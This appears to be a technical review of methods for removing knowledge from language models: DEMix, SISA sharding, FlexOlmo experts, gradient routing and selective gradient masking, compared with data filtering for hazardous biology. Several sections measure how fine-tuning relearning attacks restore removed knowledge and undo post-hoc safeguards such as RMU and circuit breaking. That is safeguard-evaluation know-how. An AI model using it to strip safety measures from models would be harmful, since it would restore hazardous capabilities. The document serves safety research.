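DEMix does 6.5 points worse than the same experts used equally, but separation is not the only cause. To keep the total size fixed, Wang and Lei made each expert 220 neurons wide, against 1,536 for the dense layer. Each text in DEMix can use only one expert, which is a seventh of the total width. CommonCrawl supplies roughly half of the training text, but its expert is the same size as the one for the smallest source. The test also used only the expert named by the label, without the Bayesian mixing that had improved DEMix in every earlier comparison.

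However, narrow experts cannot explain the whole gap. Hash Layers uses just 192 neurons per token and Switch 48, yet both do better than DEMix. They can send tokens from the same text to different experts, and each expert learns from every source. DEMix has neither advantage because it uses the domain label to send a whole text to one expert.

If memory is plentiful, developers can give each domain a full-sized expert, as Gururangan and colleagues did, and lose little or no performance on average. But each new domain leaves less room for the others if the model's total size is fixed.

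In shorter runs on 100 million tokens, the penalty rises as the routing hardens. Wang and Lei set $p_i = 1-p_a$. The second column gives the resulting weight of the text's own expert, before a small adjustment for how common each domain is.

| $p_a$ | Own expert's weight (%) | Perplexity, no shared expert | Perplexity, with shared expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 56.37 | 55.08 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 56.45 | 55.14 |
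| 0.7 | 28 | 56.91 | 55.54 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 57.81 | 56.25 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 59.49 | 57.46 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 64.32 | 61.37 |

Equal weights performed best, and the last step to hard routing reduced performance more than all the earlier steps combined. Even a small contribution from the other experts recovers much of this loss, but those experts then also learn from the domain, so removing it later would mean dealing with all of them.

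### Aligned experts that are not separable

Soft routing did produce specialised experts. Wang and Lei switch off each expert in turn and measure *alignment*, the share of domains where performance drops most when their own expert is off. SpecDrop scored 94.4%, which corresponds to 17 of 18 cases (six domains in each of three runs, with books missing from the test data). The matched model without routing scored 5.6%, and chance is 14.3%. DEMix scores 100% automatically because each text uses only its own domain's expert.

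But alignment only identifies the most important expert for a domain, which is little evidence of how much knowledge deleting that expert would remove. In an earlier SpecDrop run without a shared expert, Wang and Lei switched off the seven experts one at a time and added up the damage to each domain. The domain's own expert accounted for 84% of the total for Wikipedia and 82% for arXiv, but only 38% for CommonCrawl and 39% for C4, although all four domains count as aligned. Deleting the CommonCrawl expert would still leave most of what the model uses to predict CommonCrawl text.

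The specialisation also did not improve predictions. SpecDrop scored 45.38, slightly worse than the matched control's 45.28, but the difference is within the variation between runs. The result was similar in models with 125 million parameters, at 33.99 against 33.82. The method's settings partly explain the tie, because they make the experts' weights more equal for common domains. Under Wang and Lei's formula, a CommonCrawl text's own expert gets about 15% of the weight and every other expert gets about 14%, so there is almost no routing.

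### Whether fuzzy labels are to blame

Wang and Lei attribute the tie to the labels. A source such as CommonCrawl contains every subject, and a single passage may cover several. To measure how often passages mix topics, they cut each of 9,766 test passages of 512 tokens into eight pieces, embedded each piece as a vector, and assigned it to one of seven topic clusters. In 56.1% of passages, the pieces fell into at least two clusters.

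This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clusters are barely distinct. The text vectors had a silhouette score of at most 0.031, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.25 is a common threshold for substantial structure. Many pieces must lie near a boundary, where a small change in wording could move them to another cluster. Passages that stayed within one cluster also gained no more from SpecDrop than mixed ones did (correlation −0.001). Wang and Lei reply that experts form over the whole training set, so a passage from a single cluster need not benefit at test time. That may be right, but the explanation still has no direct support from the language data. Training on the same text with finer topic labels would be a better test, and Wang and Lei suggest labelling individual tokens in future work.

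Their main support comes from images, each of which has one clear category. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, SpecDrop raised accuracy to 79.2%, from 63.1% without routing. However, the label reveals part of the answer by narrowing the 100 classes to five. An ordinary dense model restricted to those five classes scored 85.2%.

Hard routing did badly on these pictures too, with an accuracy of 57.7%, even though the labels were clean. With a shared expert and somewhat different training settings, accuracy reached 77.0%. Fuzzy labels therefore don't fully explain the accuracy lost to hard separation. The experts also need to use what is learned from other categories, and in DEMix they can do so only through the shared parameters.

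## Training each data partition separately: SISA and FlexOlmo

In DEMix, text from every domain trains the attention layers and embeddings, so deleting an expert leaves some of what the model learned from that expert's domain. A stricter design trains each weight on only one partition of the data. Developers can then remove a partition by deleting its weights, or remove a single document by retraining only the part of the model trained on it.

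Designs of this kind can achieve *exact unlearning*. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) define unlearning a record as exact if the resulting models have the same probability distribution as models trained without it. They compare distributions because two training runs on the same data produce different models when the initial weights and the order of the data are random. The training procedure guarantees the removal, so nobody has to infer from test scores whether the knowledge has gone.

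### SISA: shards, slices and checkpoints

Bourtoule and colleagues call their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works with any model trained by gradient descent:

1. Divide the training data into $S$ separate shards, and train one model on each. The models exchange no gradients or weights.
2. Divide each shard into $R$ slices. Train on the first slice and save a checkpoint, then train on the first two slices together and save another, and so on.
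3. To make a prediction, run all $S$ models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete a record, find the model whose shard contains it, return to the last checkpoint from before its slice was added, and retrain from there without the record.

With 20 shards, a single deletion requires retraining only one, which takes a twentieth of the work of retraining them all. Slicing saves less because deleting a record from an early slice means repeating nearly all of the shard's training. On average, retraining a shard with $R$ slices takes a fraction $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3R}$ of the work for an unsliced one, so slicing makes the average retraining at most 1.5 times as fast.

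### How many shards a batch of requests affects

The saving shrinks when many requests arrive together. If each of $K$ requests falls into a random shard, the chance that a given shard escapes all of them is $(1-1/S)^K$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right].$$

With 20 shards and 20 requests, the expected number of affected shards is $20\,(1-0.95^{20}) \approx 12.8$, or 64% of the data. With 60 requests it is 19.1, which leaves almost no advantage over retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops being worthwhile once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

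If each shard instead holds one domain, twenty requests to delete virology papers affect only the virology shard, which is 5% of the data when the shards are equal in size. To remove virology altogether, the developers can delete the model trained on that shard without retraining anything.

Bourtoule and colleagues also tested grouping records by how likely their owners are to request deletion. With simulated request rates for three countries, this grouping reduced the expected retraining but made the shards unequal and lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%.

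The guarantee assumes that people choose their deletion requests without looking at the model. Using small-image datasets, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* demonstrates a practical attack on SISA in which the requests depend on the model's earlier behaviour. The models for unaffected shards keep the random choices from their original training. If the requests depend on those choices, these models no longer have the same distribution as models trained from scratch.

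### Why isolated models suit language badly

A model trained on one shard sees only a fraction of the data, which can reduce its accuracy. On two simple tasks, predicting purchases and reading house numbers, SISA with 20 shards lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. It made retraining 4.63 times as fast on the first task and 2.45 times as fast on the second. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, it lost 19.45 points in top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five best guesses), and retraining was only 1.36 times as fast. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the loss to the small number of examples of each class in a shard.

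The same problem is worse for language, because many words and facts are rare even in a very large body of text. Sharding by domain keeps related facts together, but a model trained only on court opinions would also have to learn everyday English from them. The models in the ensemble would have very different abilities, so giving them equal votes would work poorly.

An ensemble of 20 models of the usual size also needs 20 times as much computation to generate each token. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) lists this as a drawback, along with saving checkpoints and retraining, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls SISA-style methods rarely practical for modern language models, partly because of storage. Storage looks like the smaller obstacle, though. Twenty shards with 50 slices each would produce 1,000 checkpoints, which would take up about 14 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes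 per weight. Using fewer shards reduces the computation needed to run the ensemble and makes each model stronger, but, as *SoK* (2026) points out, each deletion then takes more computation.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss by starting all the models from one network already trained on public images. On a 100-class task with 10 shards, the loss in top-5 accuracy fell below 1 point. The shared network supplies general abilities, so each shard needs to add only what is specific to it. Deletion is then exact only for data in the shards, because every model depends on the public images.

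### FlexOlmo: experts trained beside a frozen public model

FlexOlmo applies this arrangement to a language model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organisations such as hospitals that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Training has three stages:

1. The developers train an ordinary dense model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of public web text.
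2. Each data owner takes this model and turns every feed-forward layer into a pair of experts, both copied from the public one. The owner freezes one copy, along with attention and all other shared parameters, and trains the other copy on private data.
3. The developers place all the privately trained experts beside the public one in a single mixture-of-experts model.

Every new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public expert, so the separately trained experts should also work together. In an experiment with four datasets, leaving out this coordinated training lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

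The full model combines the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token, with four of the eight experts active. Each expert therefore has a little over 4 billion weights, and about 3 billion more are shared. Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount used for the public model, so an owner who had to withdraw some documents could retrain one expert with a small fraction of the original compute.

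### Building the router without joint training

A router normally learns by comparing all the experts on all the data, which would break the isolation. Bourtoule and colleagues had faced the same problem when they considered training a small network to weight the models in SISA. They decided against it because the network improved accuracy only modestly and might need retraining whenever someone withdrew data used to train it.

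FlexOlmo avoids joint training by building the router matrix one row at a time. Row $r_i$ gives expert $i$ the score $r_i\cdot x$ for a hidden state $x$. To initialise the row, the data owner embeds 1,000 private documents with an existing model and averages the vectors. The owner then trains the row together with the expert, while the public row stays frozen. Stacking the rows into one matrix merges the experts, and an expert can later be removed by deleting its row.

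During this training, each expert competes only with the public one. In the merged model, an expert for mathematics might therefore score too highly on text that the code expert handles better. To limit this, Shi and colleagues add a negative constant $b_i$ to each private expert's score, so that it beats the public expert only if

$$r_i\cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x .$$

Removing this constant lowered the average score in the four-dataset experiment from 46.7 to 45.8.

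An optional step after merging tunes all the router rows together on 5 billion tokens of public text, including some documents that resemble the private data. The data owners find these documents using a small classifier trained to distinguish each private dataset from the public text, and select the ones it rates as most similar to their own data.

Tuning the router weakens the guarantee of exact removal. It adapts the remaining experts' router rows to a mixture that includes the expert later deleted, using text chosen with the help of that expert's private data. The router has only about a million weights, so it could retain little information from the deleted expert, but exact removal would require repeating the tuning without that expert and its chosen text. Skipping the tuning lowers the average score by about 1.1 points.

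### Results against merging and joint training

The table shows average scores on 24 tasks for models built from public text, mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Public model trained further on mathematics only | 42.5 |
| Separate models, weights averaged (best version) | 42.2 |
| Separate models, predictions averaged (BTM) | 43.4 |
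| Separate models merged into an MoE (BTX) | 40.0 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with router tuning | 47.8 |
| MoE trained jointly, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| MoE trained jointly, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo clearly beats the other ways of combining separately trained models, though BTX was at a disadvantage because it normally trains on all the datasets after merging and here could use only public text. FlexOlmo also does slightly better than joint training for the same compute, but a jointly trained model that sees all the data scores 3.7 points higher with twice the compute. This gap is a rough estimate of how much isolation lowers scores when compute is plentiful, since the comparison used only 100 questions per subtask.

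With all eight datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for BTM. Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their tables correspond to gains of 30% with four datasets and 24% with eight.

Voting among the separately trained models would fail because training on one domain can make a model much worse at others. Further training on code alone lowered the public model's MMLU score from 55.9% to 29.5%, close to guessing. FlexOlmo scored 60.4%, because it keeps the public expert and can choose different experts for each token and layer.

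### Leaving out the news expert

Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert. The model became worse at writing news articles, but its performance on other tasks barely changed. Ai2 (2025), the institute that led the work, quotes a claim that opting out is possible "without any major damage at inference time", and the experiment supports this for news.

This is probably because no expert trained alongside another owner's expert. FlexOlmo's shared parameters, unlike DEMix's, were finished before any private training began, and the remaining experts had learned to rely only on the public expert.

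The news test is weaker evidence about how much knowledge is removed with an expert. The public model already scored 76.0 on this task without the news dataset, and the full model scored 80.7, so removing the news expert was unlikely to lower the score much. The model continues an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model grades the result for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, so a model could score well without knowing anything about the events.

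Mathematics would be a more demanding test, because the score rises from 8.2 in the public model to 48.5 in the full one. Some of that gain would probably remain if the mathematics expert were deleted. The public model reached 13.6 after further training on educational text alone, presumably because textbooks also contain mathematics.

### What exact removal covers

Without router tuning, deleting a FlexOlmo expert and its router row gives exactly the model the developers would have built if that owner had never taken part, so a relearning test would give the same result for both. For the deleted dataset, this is equivalent to data filtering, even if nobody knows which of the expert's weights stored which fact.

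As in DEMix, developers remove a dataset rather than a subject. Shi and colleagues separated news from other web pages with a classifier, so any news articles the classifier missed are still in the public text. To remove a whole subject, the developers would also have to filter it out of the other private datasets, and out of the public text before the first stage. Deleting anything from the public text later would mean retraining the public model and every expert copied from it.

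Even after exact removal, a model may still reproduce a deleted document. Shi and colleagues gave several models the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and sampled ten continuations for each. FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert produced a near-copy for 0.7% of the documents. The public model did so for 0.1%, although it had never trained on the dataset, probably because some openings have a predictable continuation. The target after deleting the expert should be roughly the public model's rate, not zero. Deleting the expert also doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

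Later training can end the guarantee. If developers merge the experts and then train the whole model to follow instructions, the updates to attention and to the other experts depend on the output of the expert that the developers may later want to delete. To remove its data exactly, they would have to return to the separately trained experts, merge them without it, and repeat the instruction training.

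### Smaller experts and replaceable experts

Each new FlexOlmo expert adds over 4 billion weights, which limits how many partitions a model can have. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, reduce this cost by storing only a compressed version of the difference between a private expert and the public one. For a weight matrix of size $m\times n$, they approximate the difference

$$\Delta_i = W_i - W_{\text{pub}} \approx B_iA_i,$$

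where $B_i$ has $r$ columns and $A_i$ has $r$ rows. The approximation needs $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$, which is a large saving when the rank $r$ is small. It uses only one owner's expert and the public model, so removal stays as exact as before.

Pirchert and colleagues compressed six of FlexOlmo's experts in this way without further training. The model shrank from 33.27 billion to 10.75 billion weights, and its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. They chose the ranks by performance on the same benchmarks, so the small improvement may partly reflect that selection. The experts needed lower ranks for benchmarks that rely mainly on knowledge than for those that rely on reasoning, which is encouraging for keeping many removable bodies of knowledge in one model.

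*Train Separately, Merge Together* extends the approach to instruction training and reinforcement learning, but this required relaxing some of the isolation. With the shared parameters frozen, an expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task, barely above the 19.6 of a model without this training. It scored 46.4 when training could also change the embeddings and the output layer. The method, called BAR, therefore lets each expert's training change some shared parameters, including attention during reinforcement learning, and averages the resulting versions of these parameters when merging the experts.

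Developers can still replace one expert at a time. Replacing an older code expert with a newer one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score fell by more than 0.5 points. Only the new expert and the router needed training.

Deleting an expert from the merged model would no longer remove its data exactly, because its training also contributed to the averaged parameters. But if the developers have kept the separately trained versions, they can average the others again and train a new router. BAR's results include models that show what this would achieve, since the experiment added the experts one at a time:

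| Experts merged with the initial model's | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Math | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Math, code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Math, code, tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| Math, code, tool use, safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Merging without the safety expert lowers the safety score from 94.0 to 74.9, still far above the initial model's 51.3. The remaining safety probably comes from the general instruction data that every expert trained on to preserve its other abilities. The math expert scored 72.7 on safety when trained with this data, but only 43.2 without it. A developer who wants to remove an ability by removing one expert would therefore also have to keep examples of that ability out of the general data given to all the others.

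## Restricting which weights a domain may update: gradient routing and selective gradient masking

FlexOlmo can remove a dataset exactly, but its experts cannot learn from one another's data, and mislabelled text trains the wrong expert.

Gradient masks separate domains less strictly. All the text passes through one network in one training run, and the label mainly determines which weights learn from it. LACUNA used such masks to put private profiles in known weights so that it could test unlearning methods. Gradient routing and a later variant, selective gradient masking, use masks to direct what the model learns from a domain into a small set of weights, which the developers then delete to remove that knowledge.

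### The masked update rule

To train a network, backpropagation works out how the loss $L$ depends on each internal value $v$. It starts from the values $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$ and works backwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each step by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the training example $z_i$:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}.$$

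If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. A value of 0 blocks the learning signal along that path. A negative value reverses the signal, which trains the weights behind that path to predict the example worse. The forward pass doesn't change, and the mask can differ between documents or even between tokens. Applying the mask adds almost no computation.

### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues build a removal method on this rule:

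1. *Expand*: add new neurons with random weights to some of the feed-forward layers.
2. *Route*: train the whole model from scratch on all the text. On selected tokens in the forget data, let the new neurons learn normally, but weaken or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers.
3. *Ablate*: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune for a few steps on retain data to repair the damage.

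The researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. They routed a token more strongly the more common it was in forget-set stories relative to the others. For "tree", they reversed the updates to the original neurons at three-quarters of their normal strength. They routed "bird" more weakly, as it was four times as common in forget-set stories as in the others, and did not route "the" at all.

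To imitate imperfect labelling, they marked only some of the forget stories and treated the rest as retain data. They compared expand-route-ablate with data filtering, RMU, and a version of DEMix with one expert for marked forget stories and one for everything else. For each method, they measured how far the loss on forget stories rose after removal, and how much of that rise remained after retraining on 64 forget stories.

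When all the forget stories were labelled, filtering was the most robust to retraining. RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining reversed most of the increase. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage expand-route-ablate did to the model, the method was only about as robust as RMU.

With incomplete labels, expand-route-ablate beat filtering both before and after retraining. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) estimates from the published chart that, with half the forget stories labelled, routing raised the forget loss by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. However, routing also made the model worse on retain stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

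A higher loss does not necessarily mean that the model has less knowledge. Cloud and colleagues print stories from versions of the models trained on more data. When the prompt introduced a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote a fairly fluent story in which the tree is called Bob and goes to a shop for thread. The routed model wrote broken sentences about birds, squirrels on a branch and a cold winter. In another story it left out a noun, placing a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy". These samples are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the routed model still associated trees with birds and branches and had partly lost the ability to write about them.

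Missing words don't fully explain this, though. In preliminary measurements on forget stories, the routed model was better than the filtered model at predicting the routed tokens but worse at predicting the rest.

### Twenty virology tokens in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues then used gradient routing to train a model with 0.7 billion weights on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of the WMDP biology forget set, a collection of documents on hazardous biology. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight feed-forward layers.

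After training, they deleted these neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps on general web text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two documents from the forget set and recorded the lowest loss it reached.

| Test text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
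| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion alone raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general text. It was not selective, presumably because the model had not been trained to work without these neurons. After repair and retraining, the loss was still 0.18 above its starting point on hazardous biology but only 0.03 above it on general text, which correspond to increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%.

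The gap is almost as large without the 20 routed tokens, so the deleted neurons must have affected more than those words. But Cloud and colleagues did not train a filtered model of this size, so it is unclear how close an increase of 0.18 comes to full removal. An attack that uses two documents is also weak.

### Absorption

Developers who can label text for routing can use the same labels to filter it. Routing is therefore worth the trouble mainly if it also captures text that the labels miss. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption* and suggest that it works as follows:

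1. Labelled text trains the routed neurons to compute something useful for the whole domain.
2. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled text from the domain, where they improve the predictions.
3. The model then has less error left to correct, so its other weights learn less from that text.

Suppose the correct next token is "virus" and the model gives it probability $p$. With cross-entropy loss, the error signal for that token's score has size $1-p$. If the routed neurons raise $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9, the error signal shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, which also weakens the training signal for all other weights to learn the same prediction.

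This requires the routed neurons to take part in predictions on unlabelled text. In DEMix they can't, because an unlabelled forget story goes to the expert for ordinary text, which must learn about trees by itself. In the story experiment, whenever some labels were missing, the DEMix model predicted forget stories better after the forget expert was removed. The ordinary expert had been trained on all the unlabelled forget stories as well as the much larger retain set.

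Another experiment shows absorption spreading to related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and restricted the updates for one token, "California", to a single coordinate of the hidden state in layers 6–18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. Japan, NASA and Harvard appeared further down the list, so absorption may also capture knowledge that the developers want to keep.

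Absorption may not capture all of a domain's knowledge. Nardo points out that the routed region must be large enough to hold that knowledge, or the model will store some of it elsewhere. A commenter on Nardo's essay expects a subtler leak, in which gradients passing back through the routed weights train earlier layers on the same knowledge. No mask prevents this on unlabelled text. The best measurements of leakage so far come from selective gradient masking.

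### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block for the forget data. Their method, SGTM, sorts the training text into three groups:

| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole model | Forget weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole model | All weights |
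| Labelled as retain data | Forget weights set to zero | Retain weights only |

After training, the developers permanently set the forget weights to zero. The rule for retain data prepares the model for this by training it to predict some ordinary text without those weights. Expand-route-ablate had no such rule and needed a repair step.

Developers should put only text they are sure is not hazardous in the retain group. A hazardous document placed there by mistake would train the retain weights with the forget weights switched off, so absorption could not happen. Shilov and colleagues put a quarter of the ordinary text in this group in one experiment and a tenth in the other, and left the rest unlabelled.

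SGTM also applies its mask at a different point. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of *activations*, while SGTM masks the gradients of the *weights*. To see why this matters, take neuron $i$ of a feed-forward layer, with key $k_i$, value $v_i$ and activation $h_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$. If $\delta$ is the error signal at the layer's output, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = h_i\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i} = (\delta\cdot v_i)\,f'(x\cdot k_i)\,x .$$

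Masking the activation gradient of a retain neuron sets the factor $\delta\cdot v_i$ to zero. Forget data then no longer updates the neuron's key. It can still update the value, which makes up half of the neuron's weights, because the value's gradient doesn't contain that factor.

Activation masking also disrupts learning in earlier layers. The signal that this layer passes back to its input is

$$\sum_i (\delta\cdot v_i)\,f'(x\cdot k_i)\,k_i ,$$

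and the mask removes every retain neuron from this sum. The earlier weights then learn from a distorted signal. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and only afterwards discards the updates to the retain weights, which avoids both problems. It also covers every block, including attention, whereas Cloud and colleagues had masked only some of the feed-forward layers.

### Removing Spanish when some labels are missing

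Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on a bilingual collection of children's stories, with English as retain data and Spanish as forget data. They trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. Text in either language could update the embeddings. To simulate missing labels, they moved some Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

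Ablation can make the correct tokens so improbable that the loss overstates how much the model has forgotten. In their main comparisons, Shilov and colleagues therefore corrected for this simple kind of error by adjusting the model's overall preference for each token before measuring the loss.

When even 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, filtering produced a model that was clearly better at Spanish than one that had never seen any. SGTM stayed close to the model that had never seen Spanish. It removed more Spanish ability than filtering at every non-zero error rate, and it did better than the older form of gradient routing on both languages. But it learned English more slowly than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

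Shilov and colleagues express *leakage* as a ratio of token counts. They find how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need in order to predict Spanish as well as the ablated model does, and divide that by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text in SGTM's training data:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training}} .$$

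With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is therefore about 0.007. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. In the model with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for unlabelled shares of up to 40%.

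Leakage also fell consistently as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million weights, although the number of reserved neurons stayed at 64 per block. This is encouraging, but the range of sizes is narrow and the models are all far smaller than current ones. The leakage figures are also based on losses without the token adjustment, so they may understate how much Spanish remained.

The test favours SGTM in two other ways. Spanish and English share little vocabulary, so a network can separate them more easily than virology and immunology. All the missed Spanish text also went into the unlabelled group, and it would have done more harm in the retain group.

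Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring which weights would change most if the model trained on text without masks. Relative to their size, the forget weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. The retain weights received only slightly smaller updates from Spanish than from English, which seems hard to reconcile with the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but did not test this.

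### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For the more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They added no artificial errors to the labels, since articles on other subjects already contain some biology. They again reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 neurons in each block, but each block now had 4,096 neurons.

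They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They converted the losses into compute to make them easier to interpret. To do this, they trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted the curve $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

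| Method | Biology (% less compute) | Adjacent subjects (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

A high number is good for biology and bad elsewhere. After SGTM, the model predicts biology articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute. The models trained on filtered data do better than the unfiltered model on general knowledge because they train on other text in place of the removed articles. The penalty for choosing SGTM over the weak filter is therefore closer to 15 points than to the 5% in the table, a figure Shilov and colleagues give elsewhere as 6%.

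The larger loss is in adjacent subjects. SGTM keeps much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, but much less than the weak one. Absorption is a likely cause. Medical articles were mostly unlabelled, so the model could use the biology neurons to predict them, and deleting those neurons would then remove some medical knowledge too. Absorption cannot separate biology that the labels missed from medicine that shares its concepts.

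Shilov and colleagues still consider SGTM's trade-off better, because at any given loss on adjacent subjects it had a higher loss on biology than either filter. This compares the fully trained SGTM model with filtered models from earlier in their training, which is fair if a developer can train SGTM for longer. With the same amount of training, the weak filter removes slightly less biology knowledge than SGTM but retains far more medical knowledge.

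Variants of SGTM that let biology text update more of the shared weights kept more general and adjacent knowledge, but had a worse trade-off than either filter. The older method, gradient routing, did much worse, and its final losses were about the same as the weak filter's after 20% of training. The general pattern held when Shilov and colleagues removed military articles instead of biology.

### Relearning, and what there was to remove

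To test whether the models would relearn biology, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's weights on an equal mixture of biology and non-biology articles, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The RMU model needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 350 each. The SGTM model therefore needed seven times as many steps as the RMU model, or 92 million biology tokens instead of 13 million.

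SGTM's match with filtering matters more than its sevenfold advantage over RMU, which was already known to be fragile. The SGTM model had slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training whose general knowledge was no better than SGTM's. SGTM still took about as long to relearn as the weak filter. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had hidden some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

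This robustness reflects the model's failure to learn biology more than clean removal of what it learned. Even before ablation, the SGTM model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. Labelled biology articles could update only 64 neurons and one attention head per block, which was apparently too little to learn the subject. In this configuration, ablation therefore has relatively little knowledge to delete.

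That matters only if developers want a full version for vetted users, such as biosecurity researchers, as well as a safe model. A looser configuration reserved 256 neurons per block and also let biology text update the embeddings and the feed-forward value vectors. It learned biology much better, but removal was weaker. Its penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% after it, compared with 95% for the weak filter. Roland and colleagues, who also tested GRAM with partial labels, design for both versions from the start.

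### What filtering achieves at a larger scale

The case for SGTM rests on the claim that filtering fails when labels are imperfect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well filtering works in practice. The researchers filtered out text on topics that could help someone build a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens.

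Their pipeline starts with a list of keywords that a language model extracted from the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these keywords and pass without further checks. A small classifier can then examine the rest. This uses less than 1% of the training compute. The strongest filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more keywords, which is 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

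O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, even though the filter must have removed a lot of harmless biology. Shilov and colleagues note that even the classifier has a precision of only 44% when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed test results. The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP biology questions in which the model completes a statement. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as long as the best post-hoc safeguards did. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored no hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that, like RMU, scrambles the model's hidden states on hazardous text.

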